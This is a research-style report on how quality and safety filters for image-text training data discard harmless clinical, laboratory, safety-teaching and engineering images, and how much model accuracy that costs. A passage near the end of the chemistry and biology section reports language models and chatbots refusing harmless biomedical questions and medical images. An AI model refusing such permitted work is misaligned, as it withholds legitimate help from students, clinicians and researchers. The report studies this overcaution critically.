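CLIP can read some printed text, so a picture of a title page can score well when its caption repeats the title. Maini and colleagues examined 500 image-caption pairs from LAION's data by hand. In 20.7% of them, words printed in the image were the only thing that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the printed words and the rest of the picture matched.

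Maini and colleagues wanted models to learn about objects instead of lettering. Their filter, T-MARS, works in three steps:

1. Text-detection software finds the areas of an image that contain writing.
2. The filter paints over those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. It calculates the CLIP score of the painted-over image and the original caption, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

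The model then trains on the original images that remain. Maini and colleagues tested T-MARS on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, using a fixed score threshold in the third step. The model trained on the data T-MARS kept scored 33.0% on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary CLIP-score filter, and averaged 36.3% on VTAB, compared with 33.8%.

In the sample of 500 pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 images in which only the text matched the caption, 50 of the 96 in which both text and picture matched, and 76 of the 234 in which only the picture matched. Labelled diagrams of a cell or an engine would mostly belong to the group of 96, which lost about half its images, the same proportion as the whole sample. T-MARS removed the 76 purely visual images in error. Maini and colleagues attribute this to low CLIP scores and describe the score as noisy and poorly calibrated across different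 images.

They also tested how each type of image affects a model's accuracy. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures, added more images of one type at a time, and measured the change. Images with useful visual content helped by about the same amount whether or not they contained text. Images in which only the text matched the caption did as much harm as mislabelled ones. This supports keeping labelled diagrams, but the test only measured recognition of ten ImageNet classes, which requires no reading. The text-only images were also unrelated pictures with a caption pasted over them, whereas the words on a circuit diagram or a chart are part of its meaning. A model that has to interpret scientific figures needs to read, so a filter tuned on object recognition could remove some of the images that model needs most.

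The CLIP-score filter and T-MARS probably conflict over worksheets. A page headed "Parts of a plant cell" probably has a caption that repeats the heading, which would help to explain why the CLIP-score filter kept so many images from Teachers Pay Teachers. T-MARS would paint over the heading and could then reject the same page. The choice of filter may therefore determine whether the training data contains many worksheets or few, even though neither filter has a rule about education.

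### Filters built on other definitions of quality

One response to CLIP's limits is to train a model specifically for filtering. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) used such a model to filter about 42 billion images, which combined DataComp's largest pool with 30 billion images from elsewhere on the web. A model trained on the resulting dataset, DFN-5B, reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

The main finding of *Data Filtering Networks* (DFN) was that a model's skill at recognising images doesn't predict its skill at choosing training data. A model with high ImageNet accuracy can select a worse training set than a less accurate one that learned from a small amount of high-quality data. So a developer can't expect to fix a filter's treatment of technical images just by using a stronger general model. If the filter's own training examples include few well-captioned micrographs, it has little basis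 for recognising another one as good data, and DFN's success on ImageNet would not show this weakness.

Another method, MetaCLIP from *Demystifying CLIP Data*, selects a subset of the pool that is balanced across a list of concepts. A model trained on 400 million pairs it selected from Common Crawl scored 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for the same type of model trained on OpenAI's original CLIP data. Balancing should help rare subjects because very common ones take up less of the dataset. But it doesn't help a technical term that is missing from the list, which MetaCLIP derives from the concepts behind CLIP. A developer can inspect the list and add a term such as "fume hood" far more easily than correct the same gap in a CLIP score.

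## Which harmless images have safety filters flagged?

Many safety filters use the same CLIP embeddings as DataComp's quality filter, but they score a picture by how closely it resembles unwanted content rather than how well it matches its caption. They have flagged harmless pictures of gas masks, ticks, sculptures and people in zombie make-up. These filters were built to find offensive, sexual or violent images, so the results only suggest how a filter for dangerous scientific knowledge might behave.

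### Gas masks, guillotines and ticks

The clearest record comes from ImageNet, where every picture has a class label. Schramowski and Kersting (*Inferring Offensiveness in Images from Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) used CLIP to search ImageNet for offensive pictures. Their examples of offensive and inoffensive pictures came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which contains 2,941 pictures that people had rated for how moral or immoral the content was. They treated the 962 pictures with average ratings below 2.5 as offensive and the 712 with averages above 3.5 as inoffensive, and left out the rest.

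They left CLIP itself unchanged and started with the embeddings of two short texts, one about something negative and one about something positive. Then they adjusted those embeddings until offensive pictures lay closer to one and inoffensive pictures closer to the other. The finished classifier labels a new picture according to which embedding is closer. It correctly classified 96.3% of the rated pictures that the researchers had held back for testing, and 60 training pictures were enough to reach more than 90% accuracy.

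To find strongly offensive content in ImageNet, the researchers used only pictures rated below 1.5 as offensive examples. The classifier still flagged 40,501 images, or 3.0% of the dataset.

| ImageNet class | Images flagged | Approximate share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Gas mask | 797 | 60% |
| Guillotine | 783 | 59% |
| Revolver | 725 | 54% |
| Tick | 554 | 42% |

The shares in the table assume that each class has 1,331 images, the average for ImageNet. The classifier also flagged 397 images of spiders. It flagged a small share of images overall but a very large share in a few classes, as in the earlier invented example of a billion images.

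The reason for these flags is uncertain, because Schramowski and Kersting could not see why their model picked a particular image. Gas masks may have resembled the scenes of harm among the offensive examples. The 96.3% accuracy also doesn't show how many of the flags were right, because the 3.7% error rate is larger than the share of ImageNet that the classifier flagged. In addition, more than half of the rated pictures were offensive, which is unlikely to be true of ImageNet.

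Schramowski and Kersting concluded that most people would find gas masks, guillotines and revolvers morally questionable, but that these objects can't count as offensive when the purpose is to train a general object classifier. They took the same view of ticks and spiders. They recommended that people review the flags, and did not advise removing particular images. Many of the classifier's flags deserved attention, including those on swastikas, scenes of torture and misogynistic pictures. An earlier search by hand had missed some of these images.

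*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) describes a follow-up project, Q16, that turned the classifier into a tool for documenting datasets. The project is named after a question in a standard form for describing datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. After the classifier flags an image, a second model writes ten captions for it, and the most common words in the captions show reviewers what kinds of content the classifier finds.

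Q16 flagged 43,395 (2.5%) of the 1,743,042 training images in OpenImages, another labelled collection. Guns, human skulls and skeletons, dead animals, blood and wounds were prominent in their captions. Some pictures with "zombie" in their captions showed costumes and make-up, but others showed real injuries. One flagged image showed American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

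Schramowski and colleagues deliberately flagged images broadly and left people to check them. They cautioned that the classifier reflects the views of the people who chose and rated its example images. The people who collected those images were mainly from the United States. The OpenImages results were summarised as word clouds, without counts for each subject. Skeletons appear in anatomy lessons and museums as well as in horror scenes, and a word cloud can't show how many of the flagged skeleton images came from each setting.

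### Correct flags on harmless images

A filter may flag a harmless picture by mistake, as when a classifier looking for injuries flags zombie make-up. It may also flag a picture that its policy covers but that would teach a model nothing dangerous, such as a museum's photograph of a revolver flagged by a weapons filter. A more accurate classifier would stop flagging the make-up but would flag the revolver even more reliably, so keeping the photograph in the training data requires a narrower policy.

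According to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card, early versions of the image generator sometimes produced nudity in a medical context, which broke the company's content policy. A training-data filter that applied the same policy would correctly remove such images, even though a model might need them to learn anatomy.

Which images count as unsafe can depend heavily on the policy. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) introduced a Google image classifier and tested it on pictures from UnsafeBench, a public dataset that other researchers had labelled for eleven kinds of unsafe content. Google's policy on dangerous content covers images that facilitate or encourage harmful activities, such as building explosives, and its policy on violence covers shocking or gratuitous scenes. The team relabelled the pictures under these policies and decided that many broke neither, including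 some originally labelled as illegal activity or violence.

The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged benign pictures. The team reported mainly these rates because so few dangerous or violent pictures remained. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 are general-purpose models, while LlavaGuard is a safety classifier with its own, broader policy.

| Classifier | Policy it applied | Benign images flagged as dangerous | Benign images flagged as violent |
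|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Its own | 73% | 87% |
| LlavaGuard | Google's | 31% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Google's | 8% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 | Google's | 6% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google's | 11% | 4% |

LlavaGuard flagged 73% of the benign images as dangerous under its own policy, but 31% of them when given Google's policy and instructions. More than half of its flags therefore depended on the instructions rather than on misreading the images, and many of those may have been correct under LlavaGuard's policy. The 31% it flagged under Google's policy were errors.

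These rates don't apply to ordinary web images, because UnsafeBench concentrates on unsafe and borderline content. The test also used only 603 of the benchmark's images. ShieldGemma 2 had an advantage because the same team wrote the policies, trained the classifier on them and chose the new labels. But a hazard filter's policy matters most for borderline pictures, and a laboratory filter would treat every picture of a flask as borderline.

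### Thresholds that favour recall

DataComp's safety step, which removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs, left Gadre and colleagues with about 13.6 billion.

Their text filter, a model called Detoxify, gives each caption seven scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as toxicity, insult, threat and sexual explicitness. The researchers removed an image and its caption if any score was above 0.1. In a sample of one million captions, 3.6% were over the threshold for toxicity, 1.4% for insult and 1.0% for sexual explicitness. The rates for all seven categories add up to 7.3%, so the filter flagged between 3.6% and 7.3% of the captions, depending on how much the categories overlapped. A threshold of 0.01 would have been unworkable, because the insult category alone flagged 35% of the captions at that level. The researchers noticed that Detoxify performed poorly on acronyms and on languages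 other than English, both of which are common in technical captions from around the world.

The image filter caused most of the removals. It was a small classifier that used CLIP embeddings and was trained on about 682,000 images, roughly half of them sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work". It was 97.4% accurate on a test set of similar images. Gadre and colleagues also compared it with SafeSearch, Google's commercial classifier, on 40,000 random images from their pool. At the threshold they adopted, 0.1, their filter flagged 14.4% of the images, while SafeSearch classified 3.5% as likely or very likely to be adult content.

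At least 10.9% of the images in the sample were flagged by the DataComp filter but not by Google's classifier. This minimum assumes that the DataComp filter caught everything that Google's did, and it amounts to about three-quarters of the images that the DataComp filter flagged. The published comparison gives a false positive rate of 3.6% relative to Google's classifier, but the other figures imply a rate of at least 11%. If the sample was representative, the DataComp filter flagged roughly 1.8 billion images in the full download that Google's classifier would not have flagged.

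Many of those images were probably harmless, though not all were, because Google's classifier can also make mistakes. Gadre and colleagues checked by hand the pictures that Google's service rated as "racy", a milder category than adult, and found that they were benign, suggestive without being explicit, or already among the pictures labelled adult. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would have flagged about 1.2 billion fewer images, halving the share flagged to 7.2%. The researchers chose the lower threshold because they wanted to miss few explicit images.

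OpenAI made a similar choice for DALL·E 2's filters for violent and sexual images, although it had made some effort to avoid false positives. It started with a few hundred examples for each category, then set an early version of each classifier to flag almost anything suspicious. People labelled the flagged images, most of which were harmless, and the classifier learned from their corrections. But for the final run, OpenAI set the threshold to catch as much as possible. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not break the company's policy. The training set had hundreds of millions of images, so the filters must have removed millions of harmless ones.

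The filters changed the images generated for prompts unrelated to sex or violence. OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model's images showed more men than women, and the filtered model's images showed almost only men. The filters had removed proportionally more captions with "woman" than with "man", and OpenAI later compensated by giving the under-represented images more weight in training. No such test exists for scientific prompts, but the result shows that a filter can change how a model depicts subjects that its policy doesn't mention.

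OpenAI later relaxed these filters, a change the DALL·E 3 card describes as having "lowered the threshold". The training set grew, so the broad filters must have removed fewer images, but OpenAI did not publish the size of the increase.

The DALL·E 3 card also shows that some false positives come from poor labels and are avoidable. OpenAI trained a classifier to catch sexual images that the finished system produced, and at first labelled its training images by their prompts. An image counted as unsafe if its prompt looked unsafe, even when the image itself was harmless. After OpenAI corrected the labels with the help of a Microsoft image-analysis service, the false positive rate on one test fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall barely changed (87.6% and 87.4%). A filter for hazardous laboratory images would have the same fault if every laboratory in its training data were labelled hazardous,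 and adjusting its threshold would not correct the labels.

### Recent filters

The share of images that a filter removes is a poor measure of how much harmful material a dataset contained. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, one classifier flagged 1.2% of the corpus, but discarding every image that any of four classifiers flagged removed 14.7%. Strict filtering is still common. The experiments in *Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026) used LAION-Pop, a selection from a much larger public dataset, and excluded images with a "not safe for work" score of 0.2 or more. This kept over 90% of the images but may have removed nearly one in ten. According to the paper, developers of image generators rarely disclose details of their training data, so most of the evidence comes from public datasets.

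MONET, the open dataset described earlier, is one of the best documented. Aubin and colleagues first removed 1.29 million images that LAION had dropped from a safety-checked release of its own data. They then ran three detectors of sexual content, two public and one of their own, and removed another 1.19 million images that at least one detector flagged, about 1% of the images remaining at that stage.

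Aubin and colleagues examined images with different scores and acknowledged that their filters had probably discarded safe ones. Most images just above the threshold of one detector, made by the dating company Bumble, were mildly unsafe or entirely safe, often sculptures and paintings with nudity. Many images that another detector, Falcon, had rejected were not clearly unsafe. Falcon gives only a yes or no, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust, and under the union rule one yes was enough to remove an image. Their final check could not find harmless images that had been wrongly removed, because it only searched the remaining data for explicit images that the detectors had missed.

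MONET's published examples include educational images that passed all of its filters, such as a labelled diagram of a plant's roots, stem and leaves, and a card showing helium's place in the periodic table. The only documented loss that resembles scientific material came from the duplicate filter, not the safety filters. That duplicate filter treated two bar charts as copies because they had the same layout, although their titles and data were completely different.

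A smaller clean-up tried to correct its classifier's mistakes before deleting anything. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, screened 558,000 image-text pairs that had helped to train LLaVA, a widely used image-and-text model. They worked in three steps:

1. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images under a policy whose categories include weapons, substance abuse and disasters.
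2. A language model, Command R+, reviewed LlavaGuard's written reasons and confirmed 7,111 of the flags, which spared 489 images.
3. A text classifier flagged 892 captions, 472 of them attached to images that the first two steps had already selected.

Kanjula and colleagues removed all 7,531 flagged pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset. LlavaGuard's policy allows educational and informational uses, so in principle it could keep a textbook picture of a weapon. However, Command R+ worked from LlavaGuard's account of each image, so it was unlikely to notice when LlavaGuard had misread a picture. The team left it to future work to check whether the removals were accurate.

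LlavaGuard's results also show that a classifier's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on the test images. It flagged only 1.4% of the LLaVA images, but 73% to 87% of the benign images in the ShieldGemma 2 comparison. If a hazard filter treats laboratory photographs as borderline cases, the higher figures would better indicate how many it would remove.

### Who counted the harmless images?

Few of these projects measured the loss of harmless images, and none measured it by scientific field. The table lists what each one published.

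| Case | Harmless images flagged or removed | Breakdown by subject |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2021) | No count | Flags for a few object and animal classes |
| Q16 on OpenImages | No count | Word clouds |
| DataComp | No direct count, but a comparison with Google's classifier | None |
| DALL·E 2 | "Most" of the 5% removed | Changes in caption words such as "woman" |
| DALL·E 3 | No count for the training data | None |
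| MONET | No count, but examples at different scores | None for the removed images |
| LLaVA clean-up | No count | None |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Error rates on relabelled test images | By type of harm only |

Lack of labels is only part of the explanation. ImageNet's class labels made a breakdown easy, and most web images lack them, but captions can serve as a rough substitute. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count selected words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", in its captions before and after filtering. The same count could have included "microscope", "beaker" or "surgery". Aubin and colleagues used CLIP to sort MONET's images into about 2,700 classes, but they reported the breakdown only for the finished dataset.

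Outsiders can't easily check which harmless images DataComp's safety filters removed. The public release includes the CLIP scores, which let Hong and colleagues audit the quality filter, but it leaves out the pairs that the safety filters removed and the safety scores of the pairs that remain. Finding out how many of the 3.2 billion missing pairs showed laboratories, tissue samples or machinery would require collecting the images from the web again, and many may no longer be online.

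## Which medical, chemistry, biology and engineering images are most exposed?

Clinical photographs appear to be the most exposed to the kinds of filter already in use. Pictures of chemistry and biology laboratories would probably be more exposed if a developer added a laboratory filter. The evidence for this ranking is indirect, because developers have not counted their filters' false positives by field. It comes from the visual features that harmless pictures share with a filter's targets, the wording of moderation policies, and a few small tests.

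| Rank | Harmless images | Sign shared with a filter's target | Filter that would catch them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical photographs of intimate anatomy, surgery and wounds | Bare skin, blood, internal organs | Nudity and gore filters | Partly measured, on very few pictures |
| 2 | Safety teaching, museum and historical pictures | Weapons, injuries, protective gear, warning symbols | Weapons, gore and hate filters | Partly measured, on related pictures |
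| 3 | Bench chemistry and biology | Glassware, gloves, culture plates, hazard labels | Laboratory or drug filters | Inferred |
| 4 | Machining, demolition, pressure equipment, drones | Blades, metal parts, fire, smoke | Weapons and disaster filters | Inferred |
| 5 | Diagrams, charts, molecular structures | Few | Caption filters and page-level removal | Inferred |

The order is itself an inference, because nobody appears to have run one filter over all these fields and compared the losses.

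### Clinical photographs

Doctors photograph patients to document a diagnosis, follow a disease, guide a procedure or consult colleagues. Many of these photographs look like the images that nudity and gore filters are meant to remove. *Special Challenges of Sensitive Images* (Towbin, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on hospital image systems, lists photographs of trauma, surgery, wounds and whole diseased organs as common types of "gruesome" image.

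The white paper recommends that hospitals label such pictures automatically. A photograph by a gynaecologist would get a nudity label, and one from an operating room would get a gruesome label, even if it showed only a tray of clean instruments. The labels are meant to warn viewers and control access. In *Visible Light Imaging* (2022), an earlier white paper from the same group, Petersilge, McDonald and colleagues argue against restricting such photography. But the labels suggest how much a similar training filter might remove. Towbin and colleagues cite unpublished data from one organisation that labelled 60% of its photographs sensitive.

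Photographs in medical journals have some of the same features. *Finding Medical Photographs of Patients Online* examined 598 photographs from 186 case reports. About 25% showed internal organs, often through an endoscope, and 9% showed the abdomen or torso. The patient was an infant, child or teenager in 29%.

Some moderation policies would block many of these pictures. *PolicyShiftGuard*, the image-moderation benchmark described earlier, includes a sample social media policy that blocks ulcerated skin and exposed internal organs. The policy's description allows medical and educational content, but the rule that decides the correct answers has no such exemption. Read literally, the rule could block a quarter of the case-report photographs. The benchmark's policy for creative communities exempts such medical pictures. The category definitions that Xu and colleagues used allow nudity in an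 educational context, but flag wound decay, ugly scars and "disturbing medical procedures or conditions".

A written exemption helps only if the classifier applies it. *PolicyShiftGuard* tested this by giving models the same picture under two policies, one that blocked it and one that allowed it. Both answers had to be right to count as a success. Six specialised safety classifiers scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 50.6, and a model trained for the task scored 72.1. These scores cover seven categories of risk, so they don't show how well the models handled medical pictures.

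Direct tests on clinical photographs are scarce. The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023) tested commercial moderation tools on US National Cancer Institute pictures of a breast examination demonstration. Google's tool gave one picture its highest score for raciness, and Microsoft's rated the same picture "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence. The test shows that such errors happen, but it used too few pictures to give an error rate.

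A larger test found almost no errors. *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance* reports the safety ratings that Google's Gemini Pro gave to 1,026 medical exam questions with images. Gemini Pro rated the chance of dangerous content as negligible for every question, and of sexually explicit content as negligible for all but one. Exam questions may include few intimate or bloody photographs, so this result doesn't contradict the smaller test. Together, the two tests suggest that the risk is concentrated in certain kinds of clinical pictures.

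Chatbots have also refused to interpret medical images, but this is weaker evidence about filters because a refusal may reflect caution about giving medical advice. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* tested models available in May 2025 on 16 images. Gemini refused all of them and Copilot refused four, while ChatGPT and Grok answered every time. In *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, GPT-4V sometimes told users to consult a medical professional instead of answering. Accompanying text can also change how a model treats the same picture. GPT-4V answered 28 of 52 questions about tissue slides when given only the question and the image, and 47 when the researchers added the patient's clinical details.

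### Restrictions before and apart from training filters

Social media rules can affect which clinical pictures are online in the first place. *Posting With Purpose* (Botros, Mosca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 68% of plastic surgeons believed a platform had restricted their posts even though they followed its guidelines. The survey measured only what surgeons believed, but Instagram does limit nudity, with a few exceptions such as mastectomy scars, and many surgeons avoid having posts removed by photographing patients in underwear.

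*Social Media Guidelines for Anatomists* (Hennessy, Royer and colleagues, 2020) found that professional anatomy societies disagreed about posting images of human cadavers. The Anatomical Society, which covers Britain and Ireland, prohibited its members from doing so because the donors may not have consented. Dissection photographs could therefore be scarce in a training set partly because of professional ethics.

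Lack of consent can also be a good reason to leave a harmless clinical photograph out of the data, even if a model loses some medical information as a result. In *Is This Still Medical Education?*, Bujek (2026) explains that a photograph of a child's whole body can show proportions and patterns of disease that text or a cropped picture would lose. But Bujek is also the patient in childhood photographs that a textbook reprinted for years, by Bujek's account without consent. One university library withdrew 146 copies of the book.

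### Safety teaching, museums and history

Safety teaching images are especially exposed because they show hazards in order to prevent them. A training picture works best when the danger is easy to recognise, but that clarity is also likely to raise its hazard score. The picture is harmless because of its purpose, which may be stated only in a caption or elsewhere on the page.

Several of the definitions that Xu and colleagues used would catch ordinary safety material:

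- Their examples of hateful symbols include the skull and crossbones, which is also the international warning symbol for acutely toxic chemicals.
- Their category for weapons and substance abuse covers any image containing cigarettes, which would include many stop-smoking posters.
- One of their lists of content to flag has a category for public and personal health, with vaccination, hygiene, infection control and smoking cessation among its examples.

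Under the last definition, flagging a hand-washing poster would be correct. The photographs of diseased lungs on some cigarette packets could break both a rule on tobacco and a rule on disturbing images of tissue.

Images used to teach about self-harm are also exposed. *PolicyShiftGuard* records whether a picture serves medical or mental-health education, but its sample social media rule blocks self-harm content either way. Its policy for schools is stricter still, blocking real and toy weapons and animals hunting prey, even in historical or educational pictures. That may suit a children's app, but a developer who used the same policy to select training data would lose many illustrations from history and biology lessons.

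*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) provides the nearest measurement of errors on such material. It tested six safety models on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which the image or the text could seem unsafe by itself. The best model wrongly flagged 42.5% of them. The rate for real safety posters could be much lower, because the pairs were chosen to be difficult and included fictional scenes. The ImageNet result described earlier, in which a classifier flagged roughly 60% of gas mask pictures, is more direct evidence about protective equipment, though it comes from an older model.

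Museum collections contain both weapons and nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three nudity classifiers on artworks and counted every flag as an error. All three made more errors on contemporary art that had been censored than on nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. Some difference was likely because the contemporary works had already been censored. The sample social media policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* exempts violent images that are news or historical records, but the exemption only helps if a classifier recognises an old photograph as a historical record.

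### Chemistry and biology

The chemistry images at stake include pictures of glassware, goggles, gloves, fume hoods, balances and labelled bottles. Nudity and gore filters are unlikely to flag them. A drug filter might, since Xu and colleagues' category for weapons and substance abuse also covers images related to making illegal substances.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) gives examples of this kind of confusion in a safety model that judges several images at once. The model sometimes took harmless but suspicious-looking details together as signs of illicit trade or hidden explosives. It also made the opposite mistake when it mistook pills and a digital scale in an unsafe set of images for the packaging of sweets. Powders, capsules and scales are also common in teaching laboratories, so a filter could plausibly make either mistake with images of those laboratories.

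A laboratory filter would be a much greater threat to harmless scientific images than a drug filter. *PolicyShiftGuard* lists a laboratory setting among the facts that can make an otherwise suspicious picture acceptable, but a coarse laboratory filter would count that setting against the picture. It would probably remove pictures of glassware and protective clothing more often than pictures of DNA sequencers or spectrometers, which can look like office printers. No published test appears to have measured how often either kind is removed.

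Images of biology lab work are exposed in the same way, since they often show culture plates, pipettes and biohazard labels. Other biology images are exposed to existing filters. One of Xu and colleagues' categories covers pictures of animal corpses, which could include dissections and museum specimens. Images of living animals can also be affected, as with the ticks and spiders flagged in ImageNet.

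Language models offer an analogy for image filters because they sometimes refuse harmless biomedical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused some standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and some exam questions on anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. Anthropic says its biology and chemistry safeguard is aimed at dual-use content that could help malicious actors, which these questions don't resemble. The researchers could not tell whether that safeguard caused the refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) also found many refusals of routine biology tasks, and concluded that they depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology involved. Both papers tested finished models on text, so their results make similar errors in image filters more plausible but don't show that they occur.

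### Engineering

Most engineering images, such as those of bridges, gears and circuit boards, have little in common with what hazard filters usually target. The exposed images mostly come from a few subjects.

Demolition is probably the clearest case. Xu and colleagues' category for disasters and emergencies includes fires and explosions, so an image of a planned demolition could match it even though nobody was in danger. Images of fire tests on building materials could match it too.

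Machining images are more likely to be misread. The weapon detectors that Xu and colleagues used for comparison look for knives and guns, and one of their tests counted an image as unsafe if the detector found any weapon. Such a detector could mistake any of the blades, handles or metal tubes in a workshop photograph for a weapon. How often this would happen is unknown, because there appears to be no published error rate for engineering images.

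The risk to images of pressure equipment and drones is harder to estimate. A pressure tank in a factory or a drone surveying a field doesn't look much like a knife or a gun, so a general weapons filter might keep both. A filter designed to detect military technology could remove many of these images, particularly if its dangerous examples came from war news and its harmless examples included few factories or farms.

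### Diagrams, charts and molecular structures

Drawings and diagrams are less exposed than photographs to hazard filters that judge images by appearance. A filter trained on photographs of laboratories or wounds may miss a drawing of the same subject. A line diagram of an operation has no blood or skin texture, and a molecular structure is just lines and letters. Some of the quality filters described earlier may still drop these images because they contain printed text.

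Filters can also remove an image because of its caption. The caption filter that Gadre and colleagues used checked for abusive and sexual language, so it would have been more likely to remove a diagram of the reproductive system than a chart of reaction rates. A keyword filter for dangerous chemistry could instead remove a poison-control chart because its caption names a toxin, but keep the same chart if the caption were "Figure 2".

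### When one image removes a whole page

Some training sets keep whole documents, with the images in their original places among the text. *OBELICS* (2023), *MINT-1T* (2024) and *mOSCAR* (2024) all describe building such sets and discarding an entire document when a filter detects an explicit image in it.

This rule makes long, heavily illustrated documents more vulnerable. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of a field's images, and its errors are independent, a harmless document with n images survives with probability

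(1 − f)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the filter would remove 3% of documents with three images and 26% of those with 30. With an error rate of 10%, it would remove 27% and 96%. Images in the same document often resemble each other, so errors would tend to cluster in the same documents, and the filter would remove fewer documents than these figures suggest. Even so, a surgical atlas is at much greater risk than a short article with one photograph.

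Page-level removal also discards images that an appearance filter would have kept. A guide to wound care could lose its diagrams, its chart of healing times and all its text because of one photograph. The error rate should be low for figures in physics or mathematics papers, since most are unlikely to look explicit. This should hold even though the preprints in *MINT-1T* had more images per document than its web pages or other PDFs, and so more chances for a mistake.

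The measured loss across a whole corpus can be small. In *mOSCAR*, the rule for explicit images removed 0.5% of all images, including harmless ones in the same documents as explicit ones. The figure may be low partly because an image counted as explicit only if it exceeded the thresholds of two different detectors. A separate detector for child sexual abuse material used a lower threshold, to miss as few images as possible, and also removed whole documents. Pages about childhood diseases may therefore have lost more images than average, because many clinical photographs show minors, but *mOSCAR* reports no figures by subject.

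Removing the whole page makes sense for a pornographic website, where the other pictures and the text are probably unwanted too, but much less sense for a textbook chapter. *Multimodal C4* (2023), another collection of illustrated documents, describes discarding the flagged images themselves. It reports that a manual check of about 3,700 of the remaining images found none that were explicit. *mOSCAR* also reports finding none in a sample of 1,000. These samples are too small to rule out rates below about 0.08% and 0.3% respectively, but they give no sign that removing the neighbouring images made the data cleaner.

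## How much scientific ability does a model lose with the images?

A model probably loses little accuracy on a subject when a filter removes a third of the subject's images, but much more when the filter removes nearly all of them. This estimate comes from research on how accuracy varies with the number of training images that show a concept, not from an experiment that removed laboratory pictures.

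### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models handled 4,029 concepts with how often each concept appeared in the training data. The concepts came from 27 existing tests and included "goldfish", "sky" and "brushing teeth". The 34 models were 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. Their training data came from five public datasets, the largest with about 400 million image-text pairs.

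The researchers counted an image-caption pair as containing a concept only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model detected it in the image. CLIP's accuracy rose by a roughly similar number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of such pairs. The table shows this for the most accurate model on each dataset, with accuracy in percent.

| Training data | 1–10 images of the concept | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Average gain per tenfold step |
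|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 10.1 |
| CC-12M | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

Across all ten CLIP models, the average gain per step ranged from 5.9 to 10.5 points. The models trained on LAION-400M, by far the largest of these four datasets, had the smallest gains.

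Models might be more accurate on common concepts only because the training data also contains more pictures that resemble the test pictures. To check this, the researchers used a model trained on a deduplicated version of LAION that excluded the 50 million images most similar to test images. Its accuracy fell considerably, but it was still more accurate on common concepts. The same was true of a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts.

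The evidence for image generators is less consistent. Automatic scores followed the trend, but some existing human ratings did not, so the researchers ran their own small study. Six people judged whether generated portraits of 360 public figures matched reference photographs. The portraits matched better when the figure's name appeared more often in the training captions.

The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. The best model trained on LAION-400M scored 46.6% on this test and 72.7% on ImageNet. The best of the 40 models they tried scored 71.9% and 83.4%, so stronger models narrow the gap but don't close it. One of the 290 concepts was the guillotine. The ImageNet classifier described earlier flagged more than half of the pictures in that class, so a filter can remove pictures of subjects that are already scarce.

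### From lost images to lost accuracy

Suppose a model's accuracy on a concept with n training images is a + b log₁₀(n). If a filter removes a share r of those images, accuracy falls by

−b log₁₀(1 − r)

The number n cancels out, so the loss depends only on the share removed. The table gives the loss in percentage points for b = 6, which fits the LAION-400M models, and for b = 10, which is near the top of the measured range.

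| Share of images removed | Loss | If b = 6 | If b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.155b | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 56% | 0.36b | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 82% | 0.74b | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 90% | b | 6 | 10 |
| 99% | 2b | 12 | 20 |

The first three rows match the hypothetical laboratory filter from earlier, at 95%, 99% and 99.9% recall. Raising recall from 95% to 99.9% would make the loss nearly five times as large.

The fewer images remain, the more accuracy a model loses with each one removed. If a field has a million images, removing the first 900,000 lowers accuracy as much as removing 90,000 of the remaining 100,000. Narrowing a filter so that it removes 90% of a field's images instead of 99% would recover half of the lost accuracy.

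When two filters act independently, the losses they cause add together. A hazard filter that removes 30% of a field causes a loss of 0.155b whether or not a quality filter has already run. By the same formula, the quality filter in the earlier hypothetical field, which kept only 15% of the images, would cause a loss of 0.82b. That figure is probably too high, because models learn little from the captions of many of the pairs a quality filter removes, and DataComp's models improved overall after filtering.

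These losses apply only to the affected concepts. If five classes in a 1,000-class test each lost 10 points, the average score would fall by 0.05 points.

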